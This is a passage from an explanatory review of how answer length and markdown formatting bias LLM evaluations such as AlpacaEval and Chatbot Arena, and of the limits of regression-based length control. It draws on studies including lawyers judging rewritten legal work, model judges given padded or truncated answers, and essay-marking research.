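Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, compared a length adjustment with an experiment that varied length directly. Han trained a model to write short, plain answers in Korean. After training, the typical answer fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152, and the model also gave fewer of the warnings that Korean industry rules call for when someone recommends an investment, such as a warning that investors may lose their money. The share of expected warnings fell from 28% to 6% by one automatic check and from 36% to 14% by another.

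Han first added length to a regression to estimate how much of this was due to length. The adjustment reversed the result, so that the trained model seemed more likely than the original to give warnings at the same length. Han rejected this estimate because the training had changed the length, so adjusting for length removed too much of the training's effect.

Han then told both models to write answers of about 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. At 400 and 800 characters, the trained model gave 3 to 5 percentage points fewer of the expected warnings. At 100 and 200, there was no clear difference. Assigning the length therefore removed most of the original gap, but the trained model wasn't clearly better at any length.

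AlpacaEval makes the same kind of adjustment, because which model is answering affects the length. Han's result shows that the adjustment can reverse a comparison, but doesn't show that this has happened on a leaderboard. Han, who works at a company, was the study's only author and measured warnings rather than verdicts. Han also couldn't confirm from the records which version of the model had produced each set of these answers.

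### Models without answers of comparable length

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for positivity, the requirement that each model has written both long and short answers. If a model always writes more than the baseline, its answers can't show how well it would do at the baseline's length.

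Suppose nearly all of a model's answers are between two and four standard deviations longer than the baseline's. AlpacaEval's formula applies a tanh function to these differences, so their length values would lie between 0.96 and 1.00. Because the length term would barely change from one answer to the next, the regression couldn't separate it from the model's own term. The penalty discourages a large length coefficient, so the regression would tend to attribute the effect to the model instead. The model's adjusted score would then stay close to its raw one, even though the correction was meant for models like this.

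D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspected that the positivity assumption had failed in one of their own results. Training Llama 3 8B to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's answers made Llama's answers 1,883 characters longer on average and raised its length-controlled win rate by 7.0 points. Its best version gained only 2.5 points on MixEval-Hard, a set of questions with known answers.

The evidence for their suspicion is weak. The gain was 5.1 points on a later set of MixEval-Hard questions, and the two benchmarks measure different things. It's also impossible to tell from an average length how many answers were close in length to the baseline's. In the same experiments, another model's answers grew by more than 12,000 characters and its length-controlled win rate fell by 22 points, so extreme length doesn't reliably inflate the adjusted score.

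D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting a model for shorter or longer answers when its ordinary ones don't vary enough in length. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) uses a simpler check. Alongside a length adjustment for each model, it calculates win rates only on prompts where the model's answer is within 25% of the baseline's length. Qwen3-Next-80B beat the larger Qwen3-235B on the raw score and on both length-controlled scores, with all three model judges. In another comparison, which model ranked higher depended on the judge and the method.

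Comparing only answers of similar length avoids predictions about answers that no model wrote, but it can't distinguish the two worlds in the earlier example. The model wins half of its equal-length comparisons in both. In the caveat world, those comparisons come from requests where the model had no warning to add.

### One effect of length for different requests

For each model, AlpacaEval's regression treats the effect of length as the same on every instruction, and Arena's treats it as the same on every vote. The search votes described earlier cast doubt on this, because length predicted the winner less than half as strongly on factual lookups as overall.

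Suppose half of all requests are like the one about the light switch, where an extra unit of length adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning, and half are like the one about the tip, where it adds nothing. The shared coefficient would be about 0.25. Now suppose one model writes an extra unit only on the light-switch requests, and another only on the tip requests. Both are half a unit longer than their rivals on average, so both lose about 22 points, even though the extra length did not help the second model win any votes.

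Researchers can relax this assumption with interaction terms, which let a feature's effect depend on another variable. Zilinskas and colleagues tested several, including terms for whether the effects of style change as a conversation goes on. But each extra term requires more data. In Huang and colleagues' small arena, even the overall length coefficient was uncertain. The 95% intervals for the two rounds overlap, so the apparent rise between them could be chance. AlpacaEval has only 805 verdicts per model, too few to estimate many separate effects reliably.

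### What "the same length" means

Dubois and colleagues don't say how a model would bring its answers to the baseline's length. It could shorten an answer by deleting repetition, leaving out a warning or stopping halfway, and the judge might react differently to each.

Han's training data show how much two short versions of the same answer can differ. Han cut 519 long answers at the end of a sentence to match a set of short ones. For a separate experiment, Han had a model write short versions that kept the originals' qualifications and questions.

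| Share of answers with each feature | Full answers | Cut off early | Short versions written to keep qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified statements | 51.5% | 23.5% | 59.9% |
| A question to the user | 33.7% | 8.7% | 32.2% |
| A request for more information | 25.4% | 7.1% | 47.8% |

The full answers had a median of 1,076 characters, and both short versions had about 150. Cutting the answers off kept their openings, which commit to a view, but removed much of the later text that qualified it. A judge who values caution could easily prefer one short version to the other, even though they are almost the same length.

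In the caveat world, the adjusted score of 50% would be correct if the model shortened its answers by dropping the warning. If it kept the warning and tightened the rest, the correct score would be 62.5%. The regression doesn't let a reader choose between these two ways of shortening, because its length coefficient reflects whatever usually distinguishes longer answers from shorter ones in the data. That may be padding on some requests and warnings on others.

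### Whether a rough correction is better than none

Defenders of length control can reply that its developers are open about this. Dubois and colleagues list the equal-length comparison as a "simplifying assumption" and claim only "a step in the right direction". LMSYS also called style control a first step when it published the method on 28 August 2024. This is a good defence of the researchers, but visitors to a leaderboard see a score without the list of limitations.

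They can also point out that the penalty limits the damage from very short answers. But it does little about the two worlds, because in those worlds the length coefficient reflects real wins by ordinary long answers.

Their strongest reply is that using the raw score also requires an assumption, namely that none of the advantage of length is a distortion. If more than half of that advantage comes from padding, removing all of it leaves a smaller error than removing none. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier comparison of the model judge with Arena's voters.

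Yan's simulations support adjusting for an advantage that is separate from a competitor's ability, like home advantage in sport. Leaving the advantage out of the regression made the estimated strengths less accurate, and adding more competitors didn't fix this. Including it kept the error low. Length may not be separate from ability in the same way, since a model may write more because it has more to say.

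Subtracting only the unwanted part would be better than either extreme, but the votes alone can't show how large that part is.

### Ways to separate length from content

One remedy is to measure content separately, as Hu and colleagues tried to do with information mass. Checklists of facts or actions, like those in the medical benchmarks, are more precise, but experts need time to write them.

Another approach uses a second scorer that doesn't respond to length. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), researchers altered the internal workings of Google's Gemma model to see whether its answers became less empathetic. The altered model gave shorter answers. Its score from a GPT-4o judge for one kind of empathy fell by 0.40, but by only 0.13 after adjusting for length and prompt, which was no longer a clear difference. The researchers therefore relied more on their second scorer, a classifier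 that didn't reward length. They warned that adjusting for length couldn't rule out other changes in the answers.

Researchers can also rewrite answers and see how the score changes, but rewriting changes more than the feature being tested. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE* with film reviews and a reward model. One review, full of typing errors, began with a vowel and scored −7.6. They asked GPT-4o to make it begin with a consonant, and GPT-4o also corrected the errors, which raised the score to −5.6. Someone comparing the two versions might conclude that the reward model disliked opening vowels.

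Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again. This second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the opening letter made no difference. Comparing the two rewrites cancels the effect of the corrections because both contain them. When Reber and colleagues applied this method to length, they found much smaller effects than in simple comparisons of long and short answers.

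The method assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is plausible for typing errors but less so for length. If GPT-4o adds facts when it lengthens an answer and drops them when it shortens one, the second rewrite doesn't cancel the difference. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that they can't entirely avoid ambiguity about what an intervention changes, and they recommend writing precise instructions and reading the results.

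A third option is to randomise length, as Li and colleagues said they hoped to do. If chance decides whether a model is told to be brief, the difficulty of the request and the model's knowledge of the subject can't explain why some answers are longer. But the instruction may still change what the answers say. *JudgmentBench* regenerated outputs at set word counts, had people judge the pairs again, and concluded that even this couldn't separate length bias from quality.

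An experiment can separate length from content if it varies padding and content independently. Researchers could write four versions of the light switch answer: one with the warning about the power, one with 60 words of padding, one with both, and one with neither. They would then randomly assign judges to compare pairs. If padding wins votes whether or not the warning is there, judges are rewarding length itself. If the warning wins votes and the padding doesn't, they are rewarding the content of the extra words.

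## What experiments that change length or formatting show

*JudgmentBench* tested the effect of length by experiment, which a regression on existing votes can't do. Lawyers compared pieces of legal work, and the better piece had a win rate of 70.3%. A language model then rewrote the weaker piece to make it the longer of the two. When the same lawyers chose again, the better piece's win rate fell to 43.7%.

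### Lawyers and longer legal work

The study's 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. They worked on 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or drafting questions for a first interview with a client. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" versions of each piece. The researchers set the level of each version by telling Claude how much completeness, analytical depth, nuance and three other qualities to aim for.

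A more complete or nuanced answer usually takes more words. The excellent version was typically twice as long as the intermediate one, and in the original comparisons the longer version was almost always the one designed to be better.

Twelve of the lawyers later returned to judge pairs they had already seen, but with a new weaker version in each pair. Claude wrote it to reverse the difference in length, while the excellent version stayed the same. For example, if the excellent version had 2,000 words and the intermediate one had 1,000, the new intermediate version would have about 3,000.

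| Excellent version compared with | Judgements | Its win rate in the original pairs | Its win rate after the other version became longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate version | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good version | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both together | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop was 26.7 points, with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 41.1. To estimate how much of the original lead went with length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps the excellent version exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the comparison changes:

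original win rate = 50 + Q + L

new win rate = 50 + Q − L

L is the part of the lead associated with length, and Q is the rest. L is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 points. The two win rates average 57.0%, which is 7.0 points above 50%, so Q is 7.0 points. On these assumptions, about two-thirds of the original 20-point lead was associated with length, and the excellent version would win 57% of the time against an equally long opponent.

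The estimates are imprecise because they come from only 12 people. The 95% intervals are 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and 0.7 to 13.2 for Q, so length's share of the lead could be between about 44% and 94%. These intervals also don't account for the possibility that judgements about the same task resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The assumption that only length changed is also doubtful, because Claude had to fill the extra space with something. If it added sound analysis, and this lowered the excellent version's result in the new comparisons by 5 points, L would be 10.8 points and Q would be 9.5. If Claude instead rambled, and this raised that result by 5 points, L would be 15.8 and Q only 4.5.

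For this reason, the researchers call the 13.3 points "length-associated" rather than a bias. They point out that good legal work often deals with unusual cases and fine distinctions, which take space, so a longer document may contain more useful analysis. Writing to a word target may also change a document's quality in other ways.

The lawyers' speed suggests that they also used shortcuts. Half of the original pairs differed by about 600 words or more. At 250 words a minute, the extra text alone would take over two minutes to read, yet the median comparison took 1.92 minutes. Each lawyer compared the same three versions in three pairs, so they could reuse what they had read earlier. Even so, many probably skimmed, and the researchers acknowledge that the speed may partly reflect a habit of favouring longer documents.

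If the lawyers used length as a shortcut, they may have noticed which version was longer but paid little attention to how much longer. In the original comparisons, the better version won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps in length, 70.7% in the third quarter and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest gaps. AlpacaEval and Arena both adjust more for length when the gap is bigger, which would fit such judges poorly.

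The size of the length gap may matter. In the later comparisons, L was 15.8 points against the intermediate version and 9.6 against the good one, which was closer in length. But the two estimates are too uncertain to settle this.

### Padded and truncated answers

A judge that favors padding and a judge that favors completeness both tend to pick longer answers. To tell them apart, Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five model judges two sets of answer pairs. In the padded set, a model had expanded short answers from an average of 64 words to 178, with instructions to elaborate without adding facts. In the truncated set, Soumik cut complete answers averaging 485 words to roughly 40% of their length.

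The score for the padded pairs is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. A judge with no preference scores zero, and one that always picks the longer answer scores +1. If there are no ties, +0.44 means the longer answer won 72% of the time.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer, padded pairs | Picked the complete answer, truncated pairs |
|---|---|---|
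| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

Three judges favoured the longer answers in the padded set, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude marked them down slightly. All five usually identified the truncated answers as worse.

The truncated pairs show little by themselves, because a program that only counted words would score 100% on them. Together with the padded pairs, they show that Claude and GPT-4o picked the longer answer when it contained more but not when it was merely wordier. Gemini and Llama seem to reward length partly for its own sake, but they can't have relied on length alone, because a judge that did would have scored +1 on the padded pairs.

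With only 50 padded pairs, each of these scores could be off by about 0.27 in either direction. Llama and Gemini Pro show clear preferences, but those of Gemini Flash and Claude could be due to chance. The truncated set has only 25 pairs, so Llama's 88% means it got three wrong.

In 16 of the 50 pairs in the padded set, the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so a vote for the longer answer in them was a vote for the original. The results therefore measure a preference for longer answers of similar content more than a preference for padding. Some of the added elaboration may also have made an answer easier to follow, even if it contained no new facts.

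The judges' instructions also affected the results. When the judges had to reason step by step before deciding, GPT-4o's preference for the longer answer rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Both scores rose slightly further under a fuller procedure that also had them rate completeness and depth of reasoning. A judge looking for completeness may credit an answer for seeming thorough. Researchers who replace length control with better instructions would need to check that those instructions don't strengthen the preference for longer answers.

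Soumik ran these tests in spring 2025, so newer judges may behave differently. The tests also used one-way rewrites, which can change more than the feature being tested. Making each padded answer short again would show how much of the preference for padding came from other changes. This second rewrite would also be cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews in both directions cost Reber and colleagues about $60.

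### False answers that beat short ones

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) asked which faults judges would overlook in a longer answer. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in about 100 words and again in about 50. Some answers were correct, and others contained deliberate factual or language errors. One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress.

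The judges were 377 crowd workers, two language models, and 20 people whom Wu and Aji call experts, all with master's degrees from English-speaking countries. Wu and Aji turned the judges' verdicts into Elo ratings, which use the same scale as Arena's scores.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
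| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

Every kind of judge preferred the longer correct answer to the shorter one, but the language models preferred it more strongly than people did. Based on the ratings, the longer answer would win about 67% of comparisons judged by crowd workers, 68% by experts, 82% by Claude-1 and 90% by GPT-4. This fits the idea that AlpacaEval's original judge, which also ran on a version of GPT-4, rewarded length more than people do.

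Crowd workers even rated the long answers with major errors above the short correct ones, while the experts strongly preferred the short correct answers. Both language models also rated the short correct answers above long ones with major errors, but below long ones with several minor errors.

A preference for 100-word answers over 50-word ones may be reasonable, since the shorter answers probably contained less information and the instructions to the model judges listed level of detail as something to assess. A preference for long answers full of false advice is harder to defend. Arena's voters resemble the crowd workers more than the experts in that anyone can vote. But they ask their own questions, and they may know or care more about the answers than people paid to compare them.

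Wu and Aji then had the judges assess accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. The table shows the longer correct answer's lead over the shorter one in rating points.

| Judges | Overall | Accuracy only | Helpfulness only | Language only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 121 | 93 | 62 | 29 |
| Experts | 133 | 140 | 229 | 41 |
| GPT-4 | 386 | 42 | 375 | 216 |

When GPT-4 judged only accuracy, its preference for the longer answer almost disappeared. The longer answer's large lead in helpfulness is reasonable if it contained more information. Its lead in language is harder to explain, because neither answer contained deliberate language errors. GPT-4's general preference for the longer answer may have affected its language scores.

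People may have done the same with accuracy. Both answers were supposed to be free of factual errors, yet crowd workers and experts rated the longer one as more accurate, possibly because they counted missing information as inaccuracy. The experts' figures are less certain than the others because experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons in the overall test.

Asking separate questions could therefore reduce the influence of length while still giving it some credit. But an evaluation that asked only about accuracy would give the light-switch answer no extra credit for mentioning the breaker if the shorter answer contained no false statements.

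### Essay marking

People who mark essays have argued for decades about whether a longer essay deserves a higher mark. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the view that length is a reasonable clue to quality, because a writer needs space to develop an argument, and the opposing view that rewarding length is a bias in the marker. The paper cites a review that found correlations, mostly from 0.5 to 0.7, between the length of written responses and their marks.

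Their first study used 2,389 English essays by secondary school pupils in Germany and Switzerland, marked by trained raters. The pupils' measured English proficiency and their background explained 38% of the variation in marks. Adding word count raised this to 62%.

That isn't enough to show bias. The researchers measured proficiency by school grades, reading, listening and pupils' confidence in their writing, but not by skill at arguing a case. If pupils who argue well also write more, length would partly reflect that skill. Arena's length coefficient could likewise partly reflect aspects of quality that weren't measured.

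The second study asked 84 trainee teachers to mark essays chosen so that length and quality were unrelated. The essays were short, medium or long, and the trained raters had scored them 2, 3 or 4. Teachers who rewarded length itself would give long essays higher marks than short ones with the same score from the raters.

| Trained raters' score | Teachers' average mark, short essays | Medium essays | Long essays |
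|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |

The teachers gave short essays higher marks on average, mainly because they marked weak long essays harshly. The researchers suggest that these teachers may think of writing in a foreign language as avoiding mistakes, and a longer essay has room for more of them.

But the result may come from how the researchers chose the essays. Suppose the trained raters add half a mark to long essays. A short essay with a score of 2 would have earned all 2 marks for its content, while a long essay with the same score would have earned only 1.5 for its content. A teacher who ignored length would then give the short essay a higher mark and would seem biased against long ones. Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They still prefer to treat the trained raters as the better standard, which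 assumes that much of the raters' reward for length is justified.

Choosing essays in this way is like holding a leaderboard score constant and then looking at length. If the score rewards length, answers with equal scores don't have equal substance. Researchers can avoid this problem by rewriting essays, as *JudgmentBench* did with legal work, but they then have to show that the rewriting changed only the length.

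One argument for length in the debate about essays doesn't apply to language models. The pupils had 30 minutes to write in a foreign language, so a long essay was partly a sign of fluency, but a language model can produce another 200 words without any such skill. The argument that some tasks need space still applies. Fleckenstein and colleagues expect length to matter more in an argumentative essay than in an email, which readers usually want to be short.

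Outside classrooms, too, people do not always favour longer text. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, compared which comments Reddit users and GPT-5.1 preferred. On questions about academic life, the users tended to prefer shorter, more informal comments, while GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal ones. Nobody varied the length of these comments, so the difference could come from something else about them.

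### Markdown and plain prose

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because researchers can present the same content with or without headers, bullets and bold text. Soumik did this with 50 pairs and showed each pair to the five model judges in both orders. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. For every judge except Llama, this preference was stronger than any preference about length in the padded pairs.

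That reverses the pattern in Arena's regression, where length mattered far more than markdown. The judges may explain the difference, since Arena's voters are people. The test may also explain it, since comparing full markdown with plain prose is more extreme than most real comparisons. If the judges are the reason, AlpacaEval has a problem that length control doesn't address.

To compare the judges with people, Soumik and a volunteer each went through 30 of the pairs and chose the answer they would prefer to read and use.

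| Judge | Chose markdown |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% |
| Two people, average | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |

Soumik takes the gap as evidence that four of the judges are biased and that markdown has no such advantage for readers. Two people are too few to establish this. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. One of them had also designed the study, and both could see which answer used markdown, even though the answers appeared in random positions.

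The judges' preferences also depended on the subject. Gemini Pro and Claude chose markdown every time for maths, but for creative writing Gemini Pro favoured it only slightly (+0.25) and Claude not at all. Soumik concedes that the judges may be right to prefer markdown for technical answers. Headings and lists can make a calculation easier to follow and a short story worse, so some of the apparent bias in the average may be good judgement about individual requests.

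Asking people which answer they prefer can't show whether formatting helps them use it. Researchers would need to test what people do with the answer, as Nielsen and Morkes did for websites. For a chatbot, they could give some people the light-switch instructions as a paragraph and others the same instructions as numbered steps, then measure how many in each group remembered to turn off the power and how long they took. If the numbered steps made people safer or faster, style control would be removing credit for something useful whenever voters preferred the numbered version.

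### Arena's announced trials

Arena could test formatting on a much larger scale. In 2024, Li and colleagues said they looked forward to "running prospective randomized trials to assess the effect of length, markdown, and more". Arena's 2025 post *Sentiment Control*, which added emoji and tone to the regression, still described its analysis as observational and listed other emotional and psychological aspects of style as topics for future work.

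Such a trial for markdown would need no new answers. The site could show the same reply formatted to half the voters and as plain text to the other half, then compare the win rates. Because the words would be identical, any difference would come from the formatting. This would measure the effect of formatting instead of inferring it from a correlation, but someone would still have to decide whether that effect should count toward answer quality.

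A trial of length would be harder to interpret, because Arena would also have to record what the shorter answers left out.

### Padding, content and the part that could be either

Some model judges favor longer answers even when the extra words add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 chose the longer answer about 70% of the time in Soumik's padded set, although the reversed pairs make that figure only a rough measure of the preference for padding. The extra text probably has to read well, since Hu and colleagues' judge rejected answers that repeated themselves. The preference varied too much between judges for researchers to subtract a standard share from every model's score.

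Content also accounts for part of the preference. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o picked complete answers over truncated ones but did not clearly favour padded ones. In Wu and Aji's test, GPT-4's preference for the longer correct answer was nearly nine times as large for helpfulness as for accuracy, as one would expect if the extra words added useful detail. GPT-4 also preferred the longer answer on language, which suggests that it gave some credit for qualities the extra length hadn't improved.

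The evidence about people is much less specific, because none of these experiments asked people to compare an answer with a padded copy of itself. The experiment with lawyers came closest to separating length from quality, but its longer versions may have contained better analysis, more padding or both. If the researchers' simple model is right, 7.0 points of the original 20.3-point lead came from differences other than length. The remaining 13.3 points could have come entirely from useful content, entirely from padding or from any mixture of the two.
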